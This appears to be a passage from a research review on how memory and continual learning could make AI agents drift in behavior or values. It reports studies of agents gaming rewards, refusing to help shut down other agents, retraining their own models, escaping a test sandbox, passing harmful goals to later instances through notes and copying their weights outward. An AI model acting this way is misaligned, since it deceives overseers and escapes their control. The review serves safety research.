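None of these experiments followed an agent through months of real work. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) estimates drift over much longer periods, using 847 simulated workflows that represent up to 18 months of use. In these simulations, drift appeared after a median of 73 interactions, and the success rate was 87.3% in stable systems and 50.6% in drifting ones.

These figures are weak evidence about real agents. Rath modelled the general characteristics of GPT-4 and Claude systems and used the simulation's own settings to decide which answers were correct. The results therefore depend on assumptions about how agents change, which is what a study of drift needs to find out. The proposed metrics, such as changes in which tools an agent uses, may still help monitor real systems.

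### Imitation or changed values

The memory experiments show behavioral drift, a lasting change in how a system acts. This does not prove value drift, a lasting change in what the system aims for or treats as important, because an agent may be copying the examples in its context.

Several results fit imitation better. In the investment fund, agents copied even meaningless replies. Some of the newer models could identify the right goal but still kept stocks that conflicted with it. A reminder that memories were only for reference made Shao and colleagues' agents safer, as we would expect if they had been following examples too closely.

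Other results are harder to interpret. When Arike and colleagues asked the agents to state their goals at the end of the most difficult test, GPT-4o mini usually named a goal close to the one it had been pressured to adopt. Its goal may have changed for the rest of the session, or the model may have read the record of its own purchases and described the goal they seemed to serve.

The customer service agent comes closest to showing changed values, because it may have started aiming for high ratings instead of fair decisions. But it may also have copied its earlier refunds, or concluded from the ratings that the company wanted it to be generous. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by giving the agent a case in which a refund would clearly earn a low rating. An agent aiming for ratings would refuse the refund, while one copying its earlier refunds would grant it.

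Removing the notes should reverse the change in either case, because the weights are the same. Zhao and colleagues' length control is close to a direct test of this. When other text replaced the notes, the BrowserART rates stayed within three points of their original levels. In a real deployment, somebody would also have to check the tools the agent had written and any notes it had passed to other agents.

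Being able to reset an agent does not show whether its values changed while it was using the notes. If an agent retrieves the same notes every day for a year, the people it deals with experience a lasting change, even though its weights stay the same. Evidence of value drift would be stronger if the agent pursued a new aim in situations unlike those in its notes, using methods the notes did not contain. The memory experiments did not test this, because they gave agents notes about the same kind of work they were tested on, which was programming, web tasks or housework.

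It is also unclear how the most recent models would behave. The strongest model Zhao and colleagues tested was probably Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the strongest Shao and colleagues tested was GPT-5, both from 2025. In the investment fund experiment, newer models resisted the pressure that had made older ones drift, but several still drifted after reading a weaker model's record. An agent's own notes resemble such a record because they may preserve mistakes from months earlier or from the model it replaced.

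## Experiments on changing the weights after release

Deleting an agent's notes removes any bad habits it picked up from them. If a developer trains the same experience into the weights, the developer can't simply delete it. The experience can also affect more of what the agent does, because every answer depends on the weights and not just the tasks that would have retrieved a note.

### How one update affects other answers

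For each training example, a program calculates how the model's error would change if each weight rose slightly. This list of numbers is the gradient, and training moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. A standard approximation shows what a step on one example, x, does to the error on another, z:

change in error on z ≈ −η (g_x · g_z)

Here η is the step size, and g_x and g_z are the two gradients. The dot means we multiply their matching entries and add the products.

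Suppose a model has only two weights. Let x be a programming problem with the gradient (2, −3), and let z be a harmful request that the model should refuse, with the gradient (1, 2). The dot product of the gradients is 2 × 1 + (−3) × 2 = −4. With a step size of 0.01, one training step on x raises the model's error on z by 0.04. One such step hardly matters, but training consists of thousands, and a developer looking at the programming problem would see no reason to check refusals.

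Some methods limit this effect better than others. LoRA, a common way to fine-tune a model with less compute, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) measured how far a series of updates shifted a model's internal representations of text unrelated to the new tasks. With one shared adapter, the shift on mathematical text grew from 45% to 97%, because the adapter acts on every input. The other method updated a table inside the model that stores entries for short sequences of words. General text rarely uses the rows that a new task changes, so the shift reached 25% after the first task and stayed there. These figures describe internal changes, and the model's refusals might have changed much more or much less.

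Freezing a model's original weights doesn't preserve its behavior if the developer adds new weights. *Cortex* (2026), which proposes a way to train context into weights, explains that later updates change the inputs to the frozen parts and how their output affects the rest of the computation.

It is also hard to tell what an update did. If a written note allows small bills to skip a second check, anyone can open it and delete that line. After a weight edit, nobody can look up the old fact or how to restore it, according to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory. Another survey, *Learning to Remember* (2026), recommends that developers log their edits and test whether each one has had unnoticed effects in unrelated contexts.

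### Catastrophic forgetting and replay

The main technical obstacle to training a model continually is catastrophic forgetting, in which many weight updates on new examples raise the model's error on an old task. Developers usually address it with replay, which mixes examples from earlier training with the new ones.

In *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026), Abbes, Subbaraj and colleagues tested replay and gradient alignment on Llama-type models that learned from 100 billion tokens of text in each of several languages. Gradient alignment favours updates whose gradients agree, which makes the product in the formula above negative less often. Both methods made learning more stable and reduced forgetting. Replaying a small share of old examples was a better use of computing power than enlarging the model, but enlarging the model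 was better than replaying a large share.

Replay mainly protects what the developer chooses to replay. Replaying French text from earlier training may preserve a model's French, but we have no reason to expect it to preserve the model's refusals, so a developer would need to include examples of those too. Somebody who downloads an open-weight model usually doesn't have the original training examples.

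Agents can also forget when only their scaffold changes. In *Can Coding Agents Sustain Continual Evolution without Forgetting?* (2026), coding agents improved on one set of tasks by revising the software around the model. When they moved to a second set, they almost always became substantially worse at the first, especially if the sets were very different. But a scaffold is ordinary code, so a programmer can compare the old and new versions line by line.

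### Models that set their own exercises

Shao and colleagues tested whether models lose safety when they train themselves. In a method called Absolute-Zero, a single model invents coding problems and tries to solve them. A computer runs the code to check the answers, and the model earns rewards for correct solutions and for inventing problems it can learn from. The method needs no outside data, so no person chooses what the model studies.

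The researchers compared four Absolute-Zero models with the Qwen2.5 models they had started from. They used 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, 300 from HEx-PHI and more than 21,000 from SALAD-Bench, and gave the two coding models 160 requests for malicious programs from RedCode-Gen. The first three columns show the share of safe answers before and after self-training, and the last shows the refusal rate:

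| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B Base | 64.0% → 59.5% | 59.0% → 56.3% | 75.4% → 69.2% | – |
| Qwen2.5 14B Base | 64.8% → 57.0% | 70.3% → 58.7% | 78.2% → 70.8% | – |
| Qwen2.5 7B Coder | 70.5% → 63.5% | 70.0% → 59.3% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B Coder | 66.5% → 60.8% | 55.3% → 45.0% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

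All 14 scores fell. Some changes were small; on HarmBench, for example, the 7B base model gave 18 more unsafe answers out of 400. But SALAD-Bench has too many questions for chance to explain drops of 6 to 9 percentage points.

Meanwhile, the models got better at the tasks they practised. The 14B coding model's score on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 54.8% to 78.6%, so a developer who measured only ability would have seen a clear success.

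Two of the starting models were base models, so their results provide little evidence of how well assistant training survives later changes to the weights. A second method, AgentGen, is more informative because it started from an assistant version of Llama 3.1 70B. It trained this model on planning tasks set in environments that a language model had generated. The model also became less safe on Agent-SafetyBench.

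Shao and colleagues ran Absolute-Zero for 200 training steps on two 7B models and tested them on HarmBench every ten steps to see how the decline developed. Safety declined gradually, whereas it had collapsed suddenly in their customer service agent with notes. Regular tests are more likely to catch a gradual decline than a sudden one, but each new version may look almost as safe as the last, so a developer would also have to compare new versions with the original.

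The exercises were ordinary coding tasks with no harmful content. To test whether the reward system caused the drop in safety, the researchers collected the correct solutions and trained a fresh copy of the 7B coding model to imitate them. Its share of safe answers on HarmBench fell from 70.5% to 52.25%, whereas after the original self-training the share was 63.5%. So safety can decline without a reward system, and the researchers suspect that the pressure to improve at a task is a main cause. This was a single comparison on one model, but it fits earlier findings that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals.

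As a remedy, the researchers gave the self-trained 7B base model 1,000 pairs of answers and trained it to prefer the safer answer in each. Its HarmBench score rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, meaning it regained 13 of the 18 safe answers it had lost. A developer could repeat this training after every update, but that would take more computing power and human supervision, and the researchers tried the training only once.

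### A computer-use agent that clicked on phishing links

Shao and colleagues also studied SEAgent, which operates a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. It started from the model UI-TARS-7B-DPO. A tutor program gave it increasingly difficult tasks and concentrated on the steps where it had recently failed.

The researchers then gave the original and self-trained agents 140 cases from RiOSWorld, a safety benchmark for such agents. The original agent explicitly refused harmful instructions, while the self-trained one carried them out. For example, when a user wanted to post a video on social media to startle people, it started editing a horrific picture into a normal video.

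Overall, the agent completed an unsafe action in 55.3% of cases, up from 39.5%. On phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, the rate rose from 18.2% to 71.4%. Shao and colleagues say the agent completely lost its caution about such sites, which slightly overstates this result. The agent became safer in only one of the ten categories, which involved the puzzles websites use to keep out automated programs.

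Greater skill could account for some of the increase. The agent's success rate on ordinary tasks in the code editor VS Code rose from 13.0% to 40.5%, so it may have completed harmful tasks that it would previously have failed. This explanation is weaker for phishing, because clicking a bad link takes little skill. But each category had only about 14 cases on average, so the figures for individual categories are imprecise.

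### Emergent misalignment

In Shao and colleagues' experiments, training weakened caution the models already had. Training can also produce kinds of bad behavior that were absent from the training examples. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) recounts how Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, when they fine-tuned a model to write insecure code when users asked for help with Python. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

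Other narrow subjects can have the same effect. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers to open-ended questions from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%.

Researchers disagree about how common this is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only two of twelve open models, both with more than 200 billion weights. The related-work review in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the effect as robust across model families and sizes. Some of the disagreement may come from how the effect is measured. The same review cites a study in which results shifted substantially when different judges scored the same answers, and notes that the usual score doesn't separate misalignment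 from a general loss of ability.

Small details of the training data matter too. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost immediately, but this effect depended largely on the length of the answers in the training data. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

The effects of such narrow training may spread for several reasons. The model may start to play a bad character it learned in its main training, or it may infer a harmful intention from the examples. The training process may also favour a general change over a narrow one.

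The best evidence for the first explanation comes from *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). The researchers identified a small set of directions in a model's activations and blocked them throughout fine-tuning, which reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% of answers to zero. Adding the same directions to the original model's activations as it ran made it misaligned without any fine-tuning. Blocking still reduced misalignment to zero after the researchers removed the directions' partial overlap with the one that represents the model's usual assistant character. This suggests that the effect did not come simply from changing how the model behaved as an assistant.

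Emergent misalignment matters for continual learning because real work contains bad examples that nobody has labelled as bad. Programmers accept insecure code when it runs, and sales staff close deals with misleading claims. An agent trained on whatever its users approved could develop broader misalignment from these examples, beyond learning a few bad techniques. It is unclear how likely this is, because the experiments used concentrated sets of bad examples, while ordinary work also contains many good ones.

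Two common remedies are to mix the bad examples with a larger number of good ones and to train on good examples afterwards. *Conditional misalignment* reports that a model treated this way can pass ordinary tests but still misbehave when its input resembles its earlier training. For example, a model trained on insecure code might misbehave when a question is formatted like a program. A company whose agent learns from a mix of good and bad work might therefore see good test results and encounter the misconduct only in the kind of work that caused it.

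Stopping training earlier seems more promising. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found that models master their new task before they become misaligned. In most cases, stopping in time prevented the misalignment and kept more than 90% of the model's performance on the task. But a system that learns continually has no natural stopping point, so its developer would have to check alignment throughout.

### Products that learn from their users

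Cursor's code editor provides the best-documented cases of deployed models that update their weights from ordinary use. One is Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Cursor trains Tab on whether users accept its suggestions. Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data to train the next one.

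They illustrate the method with a simple reward: 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the user will accept with probability p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore earns the most reward on average by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the size of the edit. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted its suggestions at a 28% higher rate.

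Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours. The company collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns their reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights and runs a set of tests before releasing the new version. When Cursor compared versions on real users, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

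Composer also learned two ways to earn better rewards without doing better work. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the agent had used a tool incorrectly, so the agent learned to avoid low rewards by making a broken tool call when a task was likely to go badly. Later, it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the agent was editing less, and changed the rewards in both cases.

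In both cases, a commercial product's behavior drifted through changes to its weights, though neither case was dangerous. Jackson and colleagues argue that users make such tricks less likely to succeed, because people who need working code notice when they don't get it. This is plausible for an agent that stops editing, but less reassuring for one that writes code with a hidden security flaw, since the user may accept the code and so reward the flaw.

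Neither account reports how retraining affected refusals or other measures of safety. Before releasing a version of Composer, the company checks for significant regressions using tests that include its own benchmark, CursorBench. A small decline in every version, as in Shao and colleagues' 200-step experiment, could pass such tests.

An agent may also change its weights when nobody planned for it to learn. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (Irregular, September 2026) reports controlled experiments in which a coding agent was given a routine maintenance job. Without being told to, the agent retrained and replaced the model that powered both the application and future copies of itself.

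### Weight updates compared with notes

No published study appears to have given one model the same experience both as notes and as training, then compared how safe it was afterwards. *Always-On Agents* cites a benchmark in which external memory worked better than weight updates, but the benchmark measured how well agents performed over long periods, not whether they refused harmful requests.

The closest comparison between self-training and notes uses Shao and colleagues' results on RedCode-Gen. Self-training lowered the refusal rates of the two coding models by 31 and 28 percentage points. Notes lowered the rate by 45 points for Qwen3-Coder-480B and by 34 points, from 46.3% to 11.9%, for Qwen2.5-72B. The drops were larger with notes, but the self-trained models started with lower refusal rates and lost a larger share of their refusals, 98% and 85%, compared with 45% and 74% for the models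 with notes. The models also differed greatly in size and had learned from different tasks, so these figures don't settle whether self-training or note-taking is more dangerous.

Zhao and colleagues found that notes about harmless tasks had smaller effects, raising attack success by about 2 to 16 percentage points.

There is better evidence that weight updates have broader effects. Practice on coding problems made models respond less safely to general harmful requests, and training on insecure code led to models praising Nazis. The experiments with notes mostly tested agents on work similar to what the notes described, so they could have missed broader effects.

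A model's context can also produce broad misalignment. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, put harmful answers into the context of several models and then asked about unrelated subjects. When the prompt presented the answers as examples to follow, misalignment rose by 30 to 32 percentage points in one susceptible Gemini model. The effect was smaller when the prompt presented them as evidence, and results varied between models. Notes that an agent reads as examples of its own good work may therefore be riskier than notes it reads as information.

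Notes are easier to reverse than weight updates. A developer can undo a weight update by restoring an earlier version, but this also removes everything the model has learned since. If a company released a new version every five hours, it would have nearly 900 after six months. If it then discovered that version 300 had introduced a fault, it could return to version 299 and lose months of improvements, or try to train the fault away and risk changing something else. With notes, it could delete the bad entry and any others based on it, if it could find them.

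Notes can last longer than weight updates because an agent can take them from one model to the next. Letta's *Continual Learning in Token Space* (2025) counts this as an advantage. Letta develops agents with this kind of memory, so it has a commercial interest in the argument, but the point is sound. Bad lessons can also carry over this way. When a developer replaces a retrained model with a newly trained one, the old weights are no longer used, but a harmful note stays in the store and can influence the new model from its first day.

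## Arguments that durable memory lets values drift

Some AI safety researchers think that memory could change what agents aim for, as well as pass on bad habits. They give four main reasons. New beliefs can change how an agent applies its values. Its work can reward bad conduct. It can think about its own goals and save its conclusions. And it can use shared memory to influence later copies of itself, if it wants to.

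Much of this reasoning comes from a small group of writers. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, by Subramani, Arike and colleagues, introduces a 2026 series of posts by seven authors. One of them, Seth Herd, had made the argument about beliefs a year earlier. The series takes its argument about shared memory from Alex Mallen of Redwood Research. The writers' agreement is therefore weak evidence, and experiments are a better guide.

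### New beliefs and old values

Herd's argument in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* has four premises:

1. An agent with lasting memory will save new beliefs about the world.
2. An agent's beliefs determine how it applies its values.
3. Some new beliefs will therefore change how it treats people, even if its values stay the same.
4. Developers can't easily block these beliefs without also blocking useful ones.

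The last premise is plausible because people and agents rarely save a conclusion unless it could affect what they do later. A filter that blocked every belief that affects behavior would leave the store almost empty. Herd compares the agent to a child who becomes a vegetarian after realising that meat comes from killing animals, though the child may have disliked cruelty all along.

Herd's main example is an agent that aims to be helpful, harmless and honest toward people. At some point it concludes that "people" includes some AIs, and it saves this conclusion. Suppose a manager then asks it to shut down twenty idle customer service agents to save money. To see what has changed, imagine that the agent scores each action by adding up its effects on everyone it counts as a person:

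score = sum of the effects on every member of P

P is the set of people. Before the agent stores its conclusion, P contains only humans. The savings benefit them by 5 points, so the agent carries out the shutdown. Afterwards, P also contains the twenty agents, and the agent counts shutting down each one as a loss of 1 point. The score is 5 − 20 = −15, so it refuses. The numbers are invented and a language model doesn't calculate such a score, but the example shows how a larger P can reverse a decision without any change to the rule.

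Whether the agent's values have changed depends on what it would do if somebody corrected it. Suppose a programmer convinces it that the twenty agents are simple scripts and nothing like people. If it then shuts them down, only the scope of its values has changed. If it still protects them, it has come to care about AI systems for their own sake.

The example is hard to classify because a search can't settle whether "some AIs are people", as it could a minister's name, and because deciding who counts as a person is partly deciding who matters. The result for the manager is the same whether the agent has gained a new value or changed the scope of an old one. The difference matters to whoever has to fix the problem, because deleting the note or giving the agent a good argument should reverse a change of scope, but a new value might survive both.

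*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the separation between knowledge and values in language models. It argues that a model selects answers likely to satisfy its users, and that such answers usually have to be both correct and good. If so, new beliefs may often affect a model's values, which supports Herd. The paper also concludes that a model will not choose a plan completely alien to the common-sense values in its training text. This is limited comfort, because a harmful plan need not be alien. Blackmail, for example, is a familiar plot in fiction, and Gemini sometimes chose it in the contrived scenarios.

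Some experiments show that saved information can affect decisions it shouldn't. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* covers 105 scenarios in seven professional fields. Stored notes describing traits such as impatience, thrift or a tolerance for risk changed the settings that all eight models chose for unrelated tools. For example, an agent might remember that a user likes cheap flights and then choose a cheap backup plan for the company's data. The agents applied the stored notes too broadly, but nothing suggests that they had acquired new values.

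An experiment in *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) closely resembles Herd's example. The researchers studied ideas that spread from agent to agent, including the idea that AIs deserve moral concern. After agents had saved this idea in their files, the researchers asked for tips on shutting down a fleet of outdated AI agents. One agent replied that it was "not the right mind to advise you on this", because it had read files in which AI minds agreed to treat one another as having inherent worth. But the researchers had optimised the idea to spread, and the agent had not arrived at it through its own reasoning. The result supports Herd's claim that saved beliefs can change how an agent applies its values, but not the claim that agents will often form such beliefs on their own.

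### What a job rewards

Before release, a developer can remove training tasks that reward cheating and add examples of good character. In *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, Subramani and colleagues point out that an agent that keeps learning after release may get most of its training from its jobs, which nobody chooses for their effect on its character. They expect it to become more like the kind of agent that does well at those jobs.

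They compare this to how people change at work. Professionals who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, salespeople often become more manipulative, and writers who depend on clicks may care less about the truth. These comparisons are suggestive, but people who enjoy persuading others may be more likely to choose sales in the first place.

A small calculation shows how a job could make an agent less honest without anyone intending it. Suppose 5% of a sales agent's messages contain exaggerated claims. Honest messages lead to a sale 10% of the time and exaggerated ones 12% of the time. After each round, the developer trains the agent to write both kinds in the proportions found among the successful messages. The odds of exaggeration then grow by a factor of 12/10 each round:

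odds after n rounds = (5/95) × 1.2ⁿ

After 20 rounds, about two thirds of the messages are exaggerated. If the developer also deducted points for refunds and complaints, exaggeration might earn fewer points than honesty, and the same process would then remove it. The argument therefore depends on what the reward does not measure.

Subramani and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which Wang and colleagues trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI writing. They also note that many real jobs last for weeks, which could favour agents that plan further ahead and care more about distant results.

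This argument has the best experimental support of the four, at least as a claim about behavior. Composer's broken tool calls, the customer service agent's unjustified refunds, and the decline in safety among Shao and colleagues' self-trained models all fit it, but none of these results shows that the agents had acquired new values.

Rewards from one job can also affect later agents through notes. In *Memory Contagion* (2026), agents worked under biased evaluators and stored records of their work. When the evaluators preferred long answers, later agents that retrieved those records picked up the same preference. This happened even when the software condensed the records perfectly, and when as few as 20% of them were biased. But a bias toward authority did not spread in any of 15 controlled runs. Length is a matter of style, so the experiment shows only that some effects of a reward can outlast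 the agent that received it.

### Reflection that lasts

A model without memory loses any conclusions it reached about its own goals when the session ends. Subramani and colleagues point out that an agent with memory can save these conclusions, and that agents with a shared store can pass them on. They are concerned about a process that AI safety researcher Richard Ngo described in *Value systematization*, in which an agent comes to see its existing values as special cases of simpler and broader ones.

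Scientists do something similar with beliefs, as when physicists came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. Ngo's clearest example for values is utilitarians, who start with much the same moral intuitions as other people but end up caring mainly about maximising welfare. They gain a simple theory that gives clear answers, but they must accept some conclusions that most people find repugnant.

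Ngo describes this as a trade-off between simplicity and conservatism, which here means preserving the values one already has. One way to write the trade-off is:

cost of new values = their complexity + λ × their disagreement with the old values

If λ is small, the agent accepts shocking conclusions for the sake of a simple theory. If λ is large, it keeps its old values even when they conflict. Ngo gives several examples of what an AI's values might turn into:

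| Early values | Simpler value that could replace them |
|---|---|
| Emotional connection with people, or appearing trustworthy | Gaining influence over people |
| Curiosity, access to more tools, or stockpiling resources | Gaining power over the world |
| Human morality and coordination with other AIs | Benevolence toward other agents |
| Obedience and human morality | Doing what people would have wanted in some ideal setting |

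Ngo considers some such changes helpful but thinks they would be hard to predict or detect. Ngo also gives reasons to expect AIs to systematise their values less than people do. Human brains are more limited in size and data than artificial networks, so they may need simple values more. Even people mainly systematise their morals and rarely feel an urge to do the same with their taste in food.

An agent's values can also become narrower, which Ngo calls value concretisation. Suppose an agent wants resources in general, and its developer then trains it only on tasks where the resource is money. Wanting money would earn the same rewards as wanting resources, so the agent might keep only the narrower aim. Narrowing could make an agent safer if it removes a broad harmful aim that rarely affects what the agent does.

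Subramani and colleagues suggest four situations that might lead an agent to reflect on its highest aims:

- Two of its values conflict, as when an honest answer would hurt somebody, and it decides which should come first.
- Its developer encourages reflection. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, for example, expresses the hope that Claude will examine its core values and genuinely endorse them.
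- It has to act in a situation where people's preferences are unclear, so it can't simply follow them.
- It changes its view of what exists. The philosopher Derek Parfit came to believe that personal identity is nothing more than psychological continuity, and concluded that it makes no sense to care greatly about one's own future but not about other people's. An AI that valued conscious beings might face a similar question if it decided that consciousness was an illusion.

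In *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (2025), Herd thinks ordinary work might be enough to make an agent question its goals. Herd imagines an agent that collects product reviews. When it finishes sorting them, it asks why it was doing so and remembers that its user wanted to evaluate a product. It might then ask why it was following the user's request. Its instructions don't answer that question, because its most basic aims are only implicit in its weights.

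Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that several researchers disagree with them about what would lead agents to systematise their values. An agent can think carefully about how to achieve a goal without asking whether the goal is worthwhile, and developers may deliberately build agents that don't question their instructions. Many people also live with conflicting values and act on whichever feels stronger at the time. Training on long tasks discourages changes of goal too, since an agent that abandons its task usually fails. Herd replies that such training will be only just strong enough to prevent changes of goal in the situations it covers. An unfamiliar situation could then cause an agent's goal to change, and if the agent has memory, a single lapse might have lasting effects.

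They also disagree about whether a well-behaved model would choose good goals after reflecting. A kind ten-year-old usually becomes a kind adult, but Herd attributes this partly to brain mechanisms for empathy and social approval, which language models lack. On the other hand, the weights that make a model considerate also produce its reasoning, so its reflections probably start from considerate assumptions.

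There is very little direct evidence. In September 2025, Herd could find no experiment on what happens when a model reasons at length about its highest goals. The closest was a 2024 study by Lucassen and colleagues, which tested whether GPT-4-era models could move sensibly from a smaller goal to the larger one it served. Herd also mentions ChatGPT sessions in which the model called itself "Nova", claimed to be conscious and said it wanted to survive. These are anecdotes, and users' prompts may have encouraged the claims.

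The agents in the later memory experiments condensed lessons about tasks, not values, so those experiments don't fill this gap. They suggest, though, that condensing many cases into a few general rules doesn't necessarily make an agent more coherent. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 repeatedly revise its lessons, it failed puzzles it had previously solved. An agent that kept rewriting notes about its values might also become confused instead of arriving at a simple and dangerous aim.

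### Values that spread between copies

Alex Mallen made the argument about shared memory in a Redwood Research post of May 2025. It concerns different instances of one model, meaning separate runs with the same weights:

1. Now and then, an instance adopts a long-term aim.
2. This gives it a reason to make later instances share the aim, because more agents will then work toward it.
3. Shared memory gives it a way to influence them.
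4. Long-term aims that involve gaining influence are therefore more likely than others to spread.
5. Many such aims are dangerous.

Mallen's example is an agent that dislikes how its developer handles AI welfare. Unlike an agent that only wants to finish a spreadsheet, it has a reason to care what later agents want. At first it makes only trivial changes, such as replacing filler text with something more pleasant. Occasionally, it also leaves a note, in a form people can't read, that makes later instances care more about AI welfare. These instances could eventually care enough to seize control from the developer, for example by secretly corrupting the training data of future models. Mallen adds that the instances' motives might be justifiable.

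The aim can be very rare at first. If it arises in one session in a million and a company runs ten million sessions a day, it will arise about ten times a day. But it will spread only if each agent that has it passes it on to more than one other agent on average. According to Papadopoulos and colleagues, an idea that agents pass on in a share p of their encounters tends to spread exponentially once each agent meets more than 1/p others. If p is 20%, each agent would have to meet more than five others.

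One reader of the Redwood Research post objected that a scaffold's selection of text memories is probably a weaker and more benign influence than training with rewards. The reader argued that if training has not given a model dangerous long-term aims, its memories are less likely to do so. The reader later added that avoiding such aims in training reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

In 2025, Mallen called the danger speculative and knew of no clear example. Mallen returned to it a year later in Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, after xAI's Grok had for a time often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. Mallen considers the Grok episode a case of a stray trait spreading during deployment. It is weak evidence for the argument about long-term aims, though, because a trait can spread through public posts without any agent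 trying to spread it.

Mallen now thinks this kind of spread is the most plausible way for AI systems to become consistently hostile in the near future, but still considers it quite unlikely with current models because they are not reliable enough, stealthy enough or good enough at long-term planning. Of the company reports Mallen reviewed, only Anthropic's risk report for Claude Mythos explicitly discussed the problem.

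### Experiments on inherited goals

The most direct test came in October 2026, when Das, Tay and colleagues studied whether an agent that can't achieve a harmful goal will pass it on to a later agent (*Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*). They wrote 20 scenarios with two sessions each. In one scenario, the first agent wants to delete a folder it regards as a security risk, but it lacks permission. The folder is harmless and holds the only copy of a team's operating instructions. The second agent has an ordinary system prompt, an unrelated task, permission to delete files and access to the first agent's notes.

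The researchers gave the first agent its bad aims through the system prompt, because current models don't generally have them. In one version, the prompt stated the harmful goal outright. In another, it described only what the agent believed and cared about, and it contained no instruction to pursue the goal or save it. Each run counted as a success only if the first agent saved the goal and the second carried it out. This table gives the results for the ten models that the researchers could test fully:

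| Prompt for the first agent | Runs in which the second agent carried out the goal |
|---|---|
| States the harmful goal | 58% |
| Describes only values | 18% |
| Ordinary prompt | 0% |

With only values in the prompt, the rate ranged from 4% for Mistral Medium to 62% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This supports Mallen's premise that certain values can lead an agent to influence later agents without being told to. It doesn't show how often such values arise, because the researchers had searched for prompts that produced the behavior. Agents with ordinary prompts never passed on the harmful goal.

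Saved goals could also persist across many sessions. In eight tests, Das and colleagues inserted up to 100 unrelated sessions that added many new notes to the store. In five of them, the second agent still acted on the goal nearly as often as if it had just received it. The effect faded in the other three, which used the most harmful goals in this part of the study. Goals could also pass from a weaker model to a stronger one. In one scenario, the goal was for an agent to copy its own weights to an outside computer. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of eight runs when it inherited notes from the same model, and in five of eight when it inherited notes from GPT-5 Mini.

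It is less clear that the second agent's values changed. *Towards deployment time misalignment continuation evals* (2026) asks whether an agent in this position is misaligned or has merely inherited a bad state from another. Das and colleagues found that the later agents attempted the harmful action in 72% of runs when the circumstances were right, but also in 32% when they were not, for example when the agent still lacked permission or a detector was running. This favours the second explanation, since an agent that had adopted the goal as its own would presumably wait for a better opportunity. Many of these agents may have been following what looked like a standing instruction.

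The experiment also tests only whether a goal survives in memory. For a goal to become more common, as Mallen fears, the agents that inherit it must pass it on again. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested this with chains of up to ten steps. At each step, an agent exchanged messages with a new agent, and then both lost their context and kept only their files. The researchers used another model to improve the initial messages over many rounds, so the results show what is possible with deliberate effort.

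Some ideas spread through the whole chain, but their content often changed. A message about AI supremacy became a suggestion to write monitoring scripts while waiting for work. A message about American dominance became a remark that agents depend on Linux and a common type of processor. Agents kept passing the messages on just as readily after the ideology had faded.

This partly supports Mallen, because selection favoured whatever made agents pass a message on. But it also suggests that dangerous content may disappear as agents pass it on, unless something preserves the wording. Harmful ideas generally spread less well than benign ones, and Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to resist openly harmful ones completely. A short warning in the system prompt made agents almost immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited".

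An agent can also influence others without intending to. In *Thought Virus*, researchers gave one agent a bias through text that seemed unrelated to the bias. It spread through a network of six agents, weakening but not disappearing.

Recent incidents show that agents can use shared stores in ways their developers did not plan. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped their restricted environment and broke into some of the AI company Hugging Face's systems. Das and colleagues recount how the agents turned a software registry into a message board, where later agents read and built on their notes. The agents used the notes for a short-term goal, cheating on their assigned tests. In a test at the UK AI Security Institute, an agent kept its misaligned goals after its context was condensed several times. None of this evidence shows an agent spreading a long-term aim that it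 developed itself.

Agents without a task have shown no such tendency either. In the 18 runs described in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025), no agent tried to persist beyond its session. With so few runs, the true rate could be as high as about 15%. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

### How memory could help

The same researchers also see ways memory could make agents safer. They hope developers will get better at character training, which teaches a model a stable set of values and ways of behaving. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, from the same series as the arguments about work and reflection, aims for a character that would be much harder to override, even by retraining the weights. Subramani and colleagues suggest that an agent whose weights change in use could also receive a little character training before each daily update.

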